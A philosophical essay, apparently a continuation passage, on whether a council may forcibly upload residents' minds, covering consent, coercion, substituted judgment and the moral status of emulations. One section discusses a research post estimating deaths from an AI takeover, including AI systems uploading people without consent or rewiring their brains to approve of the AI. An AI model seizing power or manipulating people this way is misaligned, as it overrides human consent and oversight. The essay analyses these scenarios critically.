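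In that respect the residents have a stronger case than Ms B did. But the ruling was about treatment for the patient's own sake, whereas some of the council's reasons concern other people, and governments do quarantine people who carry dangerous infections. Also, the legal wrong done to Ms B was a trespass to her body. If a scanner could read a brain from across the street, the council could copy a resident without touching her, and a rule against unwanted touching would not obviously forbid it.

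The council may still try to persuade the residents. The judge told Ms B that she was free to reconsider and would have a lot to offer if she did.

### Plugged in by force

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can float a person in a tank and give her any experiences she likes, which she will believe are real. He thinks we would decline because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

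In Nozick's thought experiment, people choose whether to connect to the experience machine. Suppose instead that the neuropsychologists take a woman from her bed one night and connect her without asking. She wakes in what looks like her own room. Over the next 40 years she seems to write novels and raise children. She never learns what happened, and she is happier than she would have been at home.

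If felt experience is all that makes a life go well, the neuropsychologists have benefited her. Most people would still say that they wronged her. A hedonist about well-being can agree, because whether something is good for a person is a separate question from whether others may force it on her. Her contentment therefore does not excuse what they did. In a later version of the example (1989), Nozick added that we want to choose actually and freely, not merely to have the appearance of choosing.

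Experiments have weakened Nozick's original argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in one study would not plug in. But when another researcher asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine, only 13 per cent chose to leave. Of people asked to decide for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, 55 per cent chose the machine. The usual explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The council could try to argue from this that the 6,000 refuse only because they are used to having bodies, and that once inside they would be just as reluctant to come out.

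People might refuse largely because they are used to their present lives. But people are attached to their homes and languages for much the same reason, and no one thinks this makes them incompetent to refuse to move. The participants were mostly students, and they were asked which life is best, not whether anyone may plug in a person who objects.

An emulation also need not be deceived. An uploaded resident could know where she was, telephone her sister and do a job that mattered to people outside. Nozick thought a machine that gave everyone the same coordinated illusion would be less objectionable, but still objectionable. Uploaded residents who met one another would be meeting real people, so his remaining objection applies to them only in part. In this respect, forcing someone into the machine is worse than forcibly uploading her.

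In other respects, Nozick's machine is a better offer than uploading. The woman in the tank still has a body, and somebody could unplug her. Her happiness is guaranteed, and in Nozick's 1989 version the machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns readers not to think of *The Matrix*, because the machines in that film have enslaved people and viewers bring in a desire not to be exploited. That desire is a distraction in Nozick's example, but the residents have good reason for it because the council would save money by uploading them.

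### The council's four best reasons

The council could say that it is uploading people for their own good, to save them from a disaster, to free resources so that many more people can live, or for a project that needs everyone. How good these reasons are depends partly on one's moral theory.

*Consequentialists* judge acts by their results. *Kantians* hold that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and that competent adults set their own ends. *Contractualists* such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle allowing the act, and they compare people's complaints one by one without adding them up. *Self-ownership* theorists hold that each person owns her body, so others need her permission to interfere with it, however much good that would do.

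| The council's reason | Consequentialist | Kantian | Contractualist | Self-ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own benefit | Permissible if she gains enough and the side effects are small | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rescue from disaster | Permissible, often required | Wrong once she understands the danger | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| Room for many more lives | Required if the sums are right | Wrong | Disputed if those people already exist, wrong if they do not | Wrong, but her share of resources is open to challenge |
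| A project that needs everyone | Depends on the project | Wrong unless everyone's freedom depends on it | Possible if the burdens are fair | Wrong without her agreement |

**The person's own benefit.** Suppose a woman of 60 has 25 years left and would have centuries as an emulation, but she refuses because a film frightened her. John Stuart Mill wrote that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him. By this standard, the council may correct the woman's beliefs about uploading but must then accept her answer.

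Consequentialists have practical reasons to agree. Officials misjudge what is good for other people, and a policy of forced benefits would frighten everyone. But a council that was never wrong and could act in secret would avoid both objections, and a consequentialist would then have little reason to oppose it. Forcing the benefit on someone would still be wrong under the other three theories. For a contractualist this is the easiest of the four cases, because the benefit and the burden fall on the same woman and nobody else has a competing complaint.

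**Rescue from disaster.** Suppose that poisonous gas will make the region uninhabitable in six months, and that the only shelter is an underground data centre. Anyone who keeps her body will die. This removes the argument for waiting indefinitely, although the council should still wait until the last safe day. It is the consequentialist's best case for overriding refusals, because thousands of people will die if the council respects them.

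This case is also the closest to Ms B's, and the law let her choose death. Kant thought that people have a duty to preserve their own lives, but he did not think that others may enforce a person's duties to herself. Some contractualists might hesitate when death is the alternative, but a person has strong reason to reject a rule that lets others decide which kind of life she must accept to go on living.

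Mill's example of the unsafe bridge is more relevant here. If the gas would arrive in ten minutes and a resident had not heard the news, somebody could justifiably carry her to the shelter. Scanning her on the same grounds would be much harder to justify, because she could leave a shelter once she understood the situation but could not undo a scan.

**Room for many more lives.** Mind Matters' *AI and the Future of Murder* asks whether a government that found bodies too wasteful could compel people to upload. The argument for compulsion is much stronger if the resources saved would support people who would otherwise not live than if the aim is only to cut costs. Suppose the resources that keep one body alive could run 50 emulations. The 6,000 refusers would then be using enough to run 300,000. If they uploaded, they would go on living without their bodies, and there would be room for another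 294,000 people.

It matters who the 294,000 are. If they are refugees who will otherwise die, each has a complaint at least as serious as a refuser's, and contractualists will disagree about whether a refusal may be overridden. If they are people the council would create to fill the space, they have no complaint, because nobody exists to make one. A consequentialist who wants to maximize happiness may treat the two groups alike.

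Even for the refugees, the argument supports less than the council wants. The refugees need food and energy, not the refusers' brains. If the refusers hold more than their fair share, the council can tax or ration them, and few self-ownership theorists think that owning yourself entitles you to unlimited land. Forced uploading would be necessary only if a fair share were too small to keep a body alive. That would be a terrible situation, but the council would have to show that it existed before forcing anyone to upload.

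Consequentialists who value only pleasure should also worry that their argument for uploading the refusers could justify deleting them later. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* points out that the most pleasure per unit of computing might come from isolated pleasant moments that belong to no continuing person. If so, the same calculation would be a reason to delete the refusers, along with the 294,000, and run those moments instead. Consequentialists who also value lives, relationships or freedom can avoid this conclusion, but they must then count how forced uploading affects those things.

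**A project that needs everyone.** Governments conscript soldiers, summon jurors and sometimes require vaccination. Suppose the region faces an invasion and can defend itself only if every adult thinks at computer speed. A Kantian could accept some compulsion as a way to protect everyone's freedom, and a contractualist could accept it if the burdens were fair and no milder plan would work.

Few projects need everyone to take part. Vaccination campaigns and armies work without full participation, and a plan that fails if one farmer stays at home is a bad plan. Unlike uploading, conscription also ends for those who survive it, and in a democracy the people who may have to serve can vote against it, which the residents cannot do. If the project is the council's own ambition, such as sending the whole community to another star, the council is asking residents to give up their bodies for a goal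 they had no part in choosing.

### When a yes counts as consent

The council could avoid using force. Suppose it closes the hospital, sells the farmland and lets prices rise until a resident on an average income can no longer afford food. It then offers free uploading to anyone who signs a form, and 5,500 of the 6,000 residents sign.

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that autonomy requires more than being left alone to choose. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz used two examples to illustrate the need for an adequate range of options. A man stuck in a pit has enough to eat but can decide only such things as when to sleep. A fierce animal hunts a woman on an island so relentlessly that all her choices are about staying alive. A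 resident who must choose between the scanner and starvation is in much the same position as the woman.

The council might reply with another of Raz's claims, that access to bad options adds nothing to the value of autonomy, and describe life in an ageing body as a bad option that nobody will miss. But Raz meant morally bad options, and growing old is not immoral. The claim is too strong in any case, according to *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*.

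Still, a lack of good options cannot be enough to invalidate consent. A man with a ruptured appendix has one sensible choice, and his consent to surgery is valid. Brixel argues that duress from unfavourable circumstances compromises autonomy, as coercion by other people does. That seems right, but the surgeon may still operate because she did not cause the rupture.

Philosophers who write about coercion usually distinguish threats from offers using a baseline. Refusing a threat leaves you worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. "Sign or we cut off your water" is a threat. The hard case is a council that cut off the water last year and now offers uploading as a way out, because the residents lose nothing by refusing if the baseline is yesterday.

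David Zimmerman discussed a similar case in "Coercive Wage Offers" (1981). A factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a bad job there. The man is better off with the job than without it, but the offer is coercive because the owner is keeping him from somewhere he would much rather be. A second factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, may exploit the man by making the same offer but does not coerce him. Pettit's definition of interference leads to a similar conclusion about the council, which attached a disadvantage to keeping one's body before it asked anyone to choose.

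The same agreement can therefore be valid consent for one party and not for another. If an independent hospital across the border offered uploading to the starving residents, they could validly accept, as the man with appendicitis can. The council cannot use their signatures to justify uploading them, because it caused the hunger, and neither can the hospital if the council is paying it to take them.

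Often nobody intends the pressure to upload, as when employers come to prefer emulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition of *labour republicans*, who objected that workers without land or tools were free to leave any particular boss but not to do without one. They saw this as domination by the structure of society. Pettit and his allies reply that only people can dominate, though structures can help them do it. On either view, a resident who uploads because no one will hire a person with a body may validly consent to the scan and still have a complaint about how her society works.

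Suppose the council gives everyone the same allowance, which is plenty for an emulation but too little for a body. As long as the council can afford to keep people alive as they are, this allowance penalises those who refuse to be uploaded. The council's most plausible defence is that it owes nobody an expensive life. Someone who insists on drinking champagne can't demand a larger allowance, and the council may say that someone who insists on having a body can't either. But people acquire a taste for champagne, whereas everyone starts life with a body and has to feed it.

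Valid consent also covers only what the person agreed to. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* quotes a warning that people lose control as soon as they let someone scan their brain, because others can copy the result without limit. A resident's consent to become one emulation does not permit anyone to make a thousand. She should see that limit on the form before she signs, because she cannot undo the scan.

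The council can find out how much the prices influenced her and her neighbours by reopening the hospital, returning food to its old price, waiting a year and asking everyone again. If 700 of the 5,500 still say yes, it may upload those 700, but not the other 4,800, who signed because they were hungry.

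## People who cannot answer, and approval given afterwards

Apart from the 6,000 who refused, the council must decide about the 3,000 residents it never asked and the 1,000 who cannot answer.

The 3,000 are the easier group, because the council can still ask them. It might prefer to send them a letter saying that it will upload anyone who has not objected by June. English organ donation law is a weak precedent for treating silence as consent in this way. Since 2020, it has presumed that most adults are willing to donate their organs after death unless they opt out, but doctors speak to the family first, and the scheme excludes people who could not have understood it. The presumption does not apply to living donors, who must agree before a hospital removes an organ.

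Every resident who has answered so far has said no. This counts against another argument the council might make, that it already knows the 3,000 would agree. The people with the strongest objections may have answered first, but the council has no better evidence of what the 3,000 would say.

### How doctors decide for patients who cannot

Under the *emergency exception*, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if waiting would endanger the patient's life or health and nobody knows of a refusal. The exception covers only treatment that cannot wait. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a Canadian surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in the mother's womb and tied her tubes to spare her a dangerous later pregnancy. The court held him liable because he could have waited until she woke up and asked her.

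When there is more time, English doctors must act in the patient's *best interests*. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, this means considering his past wishes, beliefs and values as well as the medical benefit, and whether he is likely to recover the ability to decide for himself.

Many American courts prefer *substituted judgment*, in which a relative or guardian tries to decide as the patient would have. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time, even though the patients were choosing among familiar treatments.

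An *advance directive* is an instruction that someone gives while still competent. Georgette Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, was unconscious after a car crash and carried a card refusing blood. Her doctor gave her a transfusion anyway and may well have saved her life. She sued him, and in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld her award of $20,000. A patient can use a directive to refuse a treatment but generally cannot use one to oblige a doctor to provide it.

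The table applies these rules to three people whom someone proposes to scan destructively.

| | Unconscious man about to die | Healthy infant | Preserved brain, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exception | Arguable if nothing else could save him | Does not apply | Does not apply while storage is safe |
| Best interests | May favour a scan over certain death | Against | Unclear, since the owner may have no interests left |
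| Substituted judgment | Possible if someone knew him well | Nothing to go on | Depends on why the brain was preserved |
| Advance directive | A refusal is binding | Impossible | None |

### The dying man

Suppose that Hayworth's aneurysm patient arrives unconscious at a hospital that has a scanner, and that surgery is impossible.

Doctors can rely on the emergency exception to consent partly because they can safely guess what most patients want, such as for a surgeon to stop the bleeding. Nobody can safely make that guess about uploading, because philosophers disagree about whether people survive it. The exception also exists to return patients to a point where they can make their own decisions. A patient who had been scanned could decide many things afterwards, but could no longer refuse the scan.

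The best argument for scanning him compares the two possible mistakes. If the doctors leave him alone and he would have wanted the scan, he loses everything. If they scan him and he would have hated it, he loses an hour of unconscious life, and the unhappy emulation can ask to be switched off. The second mistake looks smaller only if whoever runs the hardware would grant that request. A hospital required by law to grant it has a reasonable case for scanning him, but the council does not, because nobody can make it switch off an emulation that it finds useful.

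The hospital may not have to choose so quickly, because it could let the man die and then preserve his brain. McKenzie and colleagues asked their biostasis practitioners how long after cardiac arrest it would become impossible to trace 95 per cent of the brain's synapses, assuming that cooling began within minutes. Most put the point of even odds between three hours and five days. These are guesses by people who believe in preservation, and a burst aneurysm would do further damage. Still, the doctors would probably have time to telephone his wife. Preservation would interfere with his body too, but he could still be scanned or buried afterwards.

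### The infant and the woman with dementia

A healthy infant is in no danger, so the emergency exception does not apply. Substituted judgment does not help either, because she has no values yet from which to infer her choice. The highest court in Massachusetts tried it in a similar case in 1977, when it considered whether Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukaemia and a mental age of under three, should have chemotherapy. It asked what he would choose if he were competent but took his own incompetence into account. Critics regard this test as a fiction, because a competent Saikewicz never existed.

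The only standard left is the infant's best interests, which count against the scan because it would risk her whole lifetime on a disputed theory. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a *right to an open future*, which adults violate by closing off choices the child should make when she grows up. If her parents wait, she can still choose uploading at 20, but scanning her now would take away the choice to live in a body. The United States Supreme Court similarly held in 1944 that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of children too young to decide.

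Scanning the infant is harder to object to if she is dying, because her parents could reasonably agree to it as an experimental treatment. But her emulated brain would have to grow, and engineers would have to write the rules for its growth, which would give them unusual influence over whether she was later glad to have been scanned.

Scanning a woman with advanced dementia would record the damage along with her remaining memories. The emulation would have dementia too unless engineers repaired the damage, and they would be guessing at what used to be there. This is an argument for scanning early, while she can still answer. If she no longer can, her earlier opinions matter more than her family's. A patient in a coma may wake up, and the council can ask him then.

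### The preserved brain

If a brain in storage is stable, the people looking after it can wait for better evidence or better technology. They would face an emergency only if the storage failed, for example because the company went bankrupt.

Whether a person who could be revived still has interests depends on what death is. On the psychological view, they may be rather like a patient in a very long coma, and never reviving them would be a way of letting them die. If they are dead, they may still have a claim of some kind. Bostrom and Shulman think there is at least a respectable case that the dead can benefit when others carry out their wishes, promote their values or build more or less accurate replicas of them. But building a replica benefits a dead person only if they would have wanted one.

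If he paid to have his brain preserved, he presumably hoped to come back, though not necessarily as an emulation. The practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed expected emulation to be the first way of reviving people preserved by today's methods, but they thought repair by molecular machines nearly as likely to be technically feasible. A man hoping for repair would not want a destructive scan, because it would destroy the only brain he had. If his daughter or a laboratory arranged the preservation after he died, we can infer little from it about what he wanted.

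The scan might also show that too much information had been lost. Four of the practitioners said that no measurement on the survey's list could convince them that a brain still held the information needed for identity and most long-term memories. The man might want to be revived whole but not with half his memories, and he left no instructions about that either. As long as storage is cheap and safe, his guardians should leave the brain where it is.

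### Consent by committee

IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, argues that an ethics committee could consent on behalf of *mindclones*, which are conscious software versions of people built from their stored data. Like a baby, a mindclone cannot agree to its own creation. Rothblatt compares the committee to the parents of a newborn, who can consent to experimental treatment as long as they have the child's interests in mind and are not mainly concerned with the success of the experiment.

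The committee would approve the work in stages. Engineers would first build the capacity to reason, then the feelings, with no self to experience them, and then the memories. Finally they would connect these parts, and Rothblatt thinks a self would then exist. The committee might first allow a brief, partial connection, much as drug companies start with small doses. Engineers would put a mindclone to sleep if their instruments showed a serious problem. Rothblatt accepts that they might accidentally create some tortured minds.

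One objection is that ethics committees do not normally consent on anyone's behalf. They decide whether an experiment may go ahead, and sometimes whether it may do so without consent, but permission for a particular child usually comes from a parent. Separating the two jobs makes sense because a committee reviews a protocol without seeing the child, as a parent does. The staged method also relies on instruments that could detect feelings and confirm that nobody was having them, and no such instruments exist.

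The analogy with birth fails for a destructive scan because the council's residents already exist and would lose their brains. Before a baby exists, there is nobody for the parents to deprive of anything.

Rothblatt also argues that a mindclone is the same person as the original, so the original's request is all the consent needed, as with cosmetic surgery. If she is right, the 3,000 must make that request themselves, not have a committee make it for them. If she is wrong, the mindclone is a new person, and a committee's consent on its behalf does not cover the original. Her proposal could help only the 1,000 who cannot answer, and only if the committee met her own condition. Because the council saves money on every upload, a committee it appointed would not meet that condition. Rothblatt expects the first mindclones to have little formal protection, because regulators won't believe that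 there is anyone to protect.

### What someone would have agreed to

Substituted judgment is a form of *hypothetical consent*, which is what a person would agree to if informed and able to reflect. The council could apply the idea to everybody and say that any resident would agree if she understood the benefits.

The standard objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday he would have sold you a painting for $100, not knowing its value, but you never asked. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. You can't demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have sold it at that price on Monday.

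That seems right, but hypothetical consent is still useful. If doctors must do something to an unconscious man, it is better to do what he would have wanted than what they prefer. In 2017 David Enoch distinguished two things that people value in autonomy: having the final say over your own life, and living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. Only actual consent gives you the final say, but a doctor who acts on your hypothetical consent may give you a life that fits those commitments.

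The unconscious man cannot have the final say, so the best anyone can offer him is a decision that fits him. The 3,000 can have both. If the council relied on a prediction of their answer, however accurate, it would take away their final say only to avoid hearing what they would say.

Whether someone would consent also depends on what counts as being "informed and able to reflect." A resident who believes that her soul would not follow her into a computer might agree to be uploaded if she lost her faith. The council may regard that loss as part of becoming informed, while she would regard it as becoming somebody else.

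### Which uploads count as deaths

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) uses hypothetical consent to decide which uploads to count as deaths. He estimates how many people would die if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions. He counts an upload by those systems as a death only if the person did not consent, and only insofar as they would not be fine with it on reflection. This includes people who would object because of what happens to them after the upload.

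The criterion allows for differences between people. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* says that when its author imagines something like teleportation, he thinks about his projects, his relationships and his future dealings with the world. A person like that might be fine with being uploaded, while a farmer who cares about his own land and body might not.

Greenblatt counts it as a death if an AI changes someone without informed consent in a way that they would find as bad as death, or that makes them an extremely different person. He mentions rewiring people's brains so that they highly approve of the AI. Under this definition, the controllers cannot reduce the death toll by altering their victims until they accept what was done to them.

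Commenters on the post disagreed about whether an upload should count as a death if the person would later accept it. One commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a modest life in a body, and an uploaded life with perhaps a thousand times the standard of living. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The commenter thought that most people would not call the upload a death if they were fully informed, but that most would consider it closer to death than not given their present beliefs. The commenter wondered whether a poll might settle this. It probably wouldn't, because a poll would record present beliefs, and the disagreement is over whether those beliefs or the reflective ones should decide.

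The same commenter could also imagine an AI reasonably telling people that it knew better than they did what they would want after thinking about it for a month. Another commenter pointed out that many people, including religious people who hope their souls will go on, would be more afraid of being uploaded and traded to aliens than of dying.

Greenblatt replied that the question was messy, especially if the AI uploaded someone because it knew she would be fine with it. He was tempted not to call that a death, but he didn't think his totals would change much if every upload without informed consent counted as a death. He also thought it would be natural for an AI that cared even slightly about people to avoid uploading anyone who regards uploading as death, unless there was no better option. So he and the commenter disagreed more about what such an AI would do than about whether to call these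 uploads deaths.

The criterion is reasonable for counting casualties, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to scan anybody. Suppose the council scans two sisters on the same morning, then gives one a house by the sea and puts the other to work for a century. On reflection, the first is fine with having been uploaded and the second is not, so by this criterion only the second has died, though the technicians did exactly the same thing to both. The criterion works as a measure of how badly things turned out for each sister, but the council could only guess the result when it scanned them. Uploading someone may also be kidnapping even if it doesn't count as a death.

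### Being glad afterwards

The council might appeal to what the residents will actually think once they are uploaded. Gerald Dworkin, in "Paternalism" (1972), called this *future-oriented consent*. A parent who makes a child go to the dentist is betting that the child will eventually see the point.

Children usually do, and they grow up whether or not anyone forces them to see the dentist, so their later judgment is fairly independent of the decision. The 3,000 are already adults. For adults, Dworkin required the authorities to prove the harm they wanted to prevent, and to use an alternative that did not restrict liberty if there was one, even if it cost more. The council could leave the residents in their bodies and pay for their food.

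In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave an example of how appeals to later approval can go wrong. He imagined two rational people with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their will. Rawls thought we would not be permitted to use this process, even though both people would end up sincerely holding their new beliefs.

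People also lower their expectations to fit what they can get. Philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village that lacked reliable clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to expect better. An uploaded resident can't get her body back, so she has good reason to stop wanting it.

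One danger of this argument is that people can use it to dismiss what others say about their own lives. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that we can't dismiss this as adaptation unless we have already assumed that disability is bad for them. The council should likewise believe an uploaded woman who says she likes her life now. Believing her doesn't commit anyone to thinking it was right to scan her.

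L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows why even sincere approval is hard to rely on when deciding in advance. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love it, and they say you can't understand until you try. But becoming a vampire changes what people enjoy, so their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you don't know what the new one is like and your preferences will change.

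Paul allows that someone could rationally choose such a change to discover what it is like. A resident might upload herself for that reason, but the council wouldn't be making the discovery, so it has no such reason to upload her.

All of this assumes that the person who approves is the person the council scanned. If the biological view is right, the approval comes from somebody else, who may not be a good judge of the scan because she owes her existence to it.

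### Approval from a mind that others can edit

The vampires at least still had their own minds, but whoever runs an emulation can change what it remembers, wants and enjoys before asking whether it approves.

Suppose an outside observer thinks life on the council's computers is equally likely to be good or bad. If 95 per cent of residents would approve of a good life there and 10 per cent would approve of a bad one, then approval from a randomly chosen resident should raise the observer's confidence that life there is good from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. But if the council edits the residents so that 95 per cent would approve of a bad life too, their approval is no evidence that life there is good, and the observer's confidence should stay at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.95), or 50 per cent.

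The council could get similar results without directly editing anyone's values. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the most effective attack on all the copies. The council could start 1,000 copies of a woman, try a different speech on each, and give the most successful speech to the copy it meant to keep. That copy would think she had heard a good argument and changed her mind.

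Writing about AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, even for minds as capable as a human adult's. They think creators should make minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but should avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve. The second condition matters because a designer could satisfy the first by building a mind that consents to its misery. They are discussing designed minds, whereas an uploaded person arrives with values from her earlier life, though this difference matters less the more the council edits her.

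They also suggest a safeguard: earlier saved states of a digital mind would observe the effects of later changes and then approve or veto them. Suppose the council wants to make a resident less anxious. It stores a copy of her, makes the change and lets the changed version live for a month. Then it starts the stored copy, which observes how the changed version has been living and decides whether the change should stand. The stored copy still has the old values, so the change can't have corrupted its judgment.

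Asking the stored copy is a better test than asking the changed version, but the council could cheat. Suppose the copy's answer depended on how the council presented the evidence, and it had a 20 per cent chance of approving. The council could start it afresh ten times and report only the approval. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. To prevent this, somebody outside the council would have to hold the saved states and decide what evidence the copy saw.

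The council could also make 50 small changes and have each approved by the state just before it, even if the first state would have been horrified by the result. To prevent this, the first state should review the total change from time to time. But the stored copy is a person while it runs, so somebody must decide what happens to it after it votes. If it uses its veto, restoring the old state may mean ending someone who has lived for a month and wants to continue.

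The veto also comes too late to stop the upload. After a destructive scan, the earliest saved state is the scan. If the council had forced the scan on one of the 6,000, her stored copy would presumably still refuse when it woke up.

### When 95 per cent approve

Suppose the council uploads all 10,000 residents. A year later it surveys the 9,000 who were able to answer questions before the scan, and announces that 95 per cent of them, or 8,550 people, approve. Even if all 450 who disapprove had refused beforehand, 5,550 of the 6,000 refusers must have changed their minds. Either life as an emulation is much better than they expected, or the council has done something to them that changed their answers.

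Before taking the figure seriously, an outsider would need the record of every change the council made to the residents' minds, and the original scans to check the record against. It would also help to know what the residents said in their first hour, before anyone had time to edit or persuade them. If only 5 per cent approved at first, somebody should find out what happened in between. The speed of the computers matters too, because at 100 times natural speed the residents would have had a century of subjective time to get used to their situation.

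The outsider would also need to know who was missing. Suppose the council had left 3,000 complainers switched off and 5,700 of the other 6,000 residents approved. That would be 95 per cent of the residents who were running, but only 63 per cent of all 9,000. Greenblatt agrees with a commenter that paused uploads whom nobody ever restarts count as dead. On that view, if the council never restarted the complainers, it would have raised its approval rating by killing them. The council could also raise its rating by copying residents who approve. If it ran 19 copies of one resident who approves and one copy of another who doesn't, it would get 95 per cent approval from two people who disagree.

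If the survey's only alternative to running is deletion, a resident who approves may just mean that she would rather exist. She might be glad to be alive and still think the council had no right to scan her, much as a refugee can love her new country without forgiving the people who drove her out of the old one. The survey should ask about these separately. It should also offer real alternatives, such as a robot body or a move to a computer the council does not control, and count how many residents take them. Residents cannot be expected to answer frankly if the council can read their thoughts, so someone else would have to run the survey.

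If the figure passed all these tests, it would be good evidence that most of the residents liked their new lives. It would not give the council permission after the fact, because on the day of the scan the council took a risk with people who had refused or whom it had not bothered to ask. The 8,550 are free to forgive the council for that. The figure would be more useful in the next region, where people could read it before agreeing or refusing.

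The 8,550 who approve cannot forgive the council on behalf of the 450 who object. A majority cannot consent to a scan for everyone else, and the objectors have lost something the council can't return. It owes them an admission that it wronged them and whatever comes closest to what they lost, including a new body if anyone learns to make one. They should be able to leave for other hardware, to be paused, or to stop for good if that is their settled wish. The council could edit all 450 so that they approve, but they should be free to keep objecting for as long as they run.

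## What standing an uploaded person has

The 450 objectors have a valid complaint against the council only if they matter morally for their own sake. If they are just software, the council can ignore their objections without wronging them.

### Two principles of non-discrimination

In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles about beings that have the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, adopt both:

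- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if two such beings differ only in the substrate that implements them, such as neurons or silicon chips, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if two such beings differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

An uploaded resident differs from the woman who went into the scanner in both respects, so neither principle is enough on its own. An intermediate case connects them. Suppose the engineers use her scan to grow an identical living brain and body.

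1. The regrown woman differs from the original only in how she came into existence, so they have the same moral status.
2. The emulation differs from the regrown woman only in substrate, so they also have the same moral status.
3. So the emulation has the same moral status as the original.

This argument holds even if the original died in the scanner, because a new person matters as much as the original did. But it assumes that the emulation functions and feels as the original did.

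Beings with the same moral status may still need different treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that goes to a younger patient because she will benefit more from it. Unlike a resident with a body, an emulation needs protection from unauthorised copying and has no use for a flu vaccine.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can be conscious. John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have experiences. But a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is about whether a simulated brain would likewise really be conscious, or would only model consciousness as a simulated storm models rain.

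Chalmers argues that it is more like addition, using the same neuron-by-neuron replacement as in his argument for survival. If silicon could not support consciousness, Dave's experience would have to vanish when surgeons replaced some particular neuron, or fade gradually as they worked. Sudden disappearance seems arbitrary. If it faded, Dave would keep insisting that his coffee tasted strong when he could hardly taste it, because the silicon parts would make him talk exactly as before. He would be thinking clearly but be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the experience stays the same. Someone who holds the biological view can still accept the fading, since nobody has observed such a case.

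A few theories rule out consciousness in ordinary computers without requiring that a conscious being be alive. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so a computer's chips could be unable to support it whatever program they ran.

Only a minority of the people who study the subject hold these views. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67 per cent thought machines could be conscious and 12 per cent thought they could not. The questions concerned machines in general, and some doubters might make an exception for a close copy of a human brain. Still, the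 surveys record only opinion, and there is no instrument for measuring consciousness.

In "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the system it copies, and treat it accordingly. He was thinking mainly of animals, which researchers will emulate first. If a procedure would call for painkillers in a real mouse, researchers should give the emulated mouse a virtual equivalent. The rule makes sense because cruelty to a conscious emulation could cause terrible suffering, which is far worse than wasting some computing time on kindness to an unconscious one.

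Even a low probability that an emulation is conscious would require care. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that an emulation has interests comparable to a human being's. They point out that nobody would let an airline or a drinks company impose a 1 per cent risk of serious harm on its customers without a very good reason.

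Sandberg's rule is about how to treat emulations that exist. It doesn't justify making them, because uncertainty about whether emulations are conscious is also a reason not to destroy a resident's brain. The council would be cheating if it assumed that emulations are conscious when defending the scan, then assumed that they aren't when deciding how to treat them.

### Minds that can be copied

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that even a conscious emulation might differ morally from a human being because it can be copied. He suggests that deleting one copy while others exist might be like damaging property, and that only deleting the last copy would be like murder.

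It may also be impossible to copy a human mind exactly. Under the *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics, no physical process can make an exact copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The theorem doesn't prevent uploading if everything that matters in a brain is in its larger-scale features, such as the strengths of its synapses. But Aaronson describes a speculative picture in which some quantum states dating back to the early universe affect whether particular neurons fire. Nobody could copy those states or predict their effects, even as probabilities. An emulation would then lack a kind of freedom that the original had.

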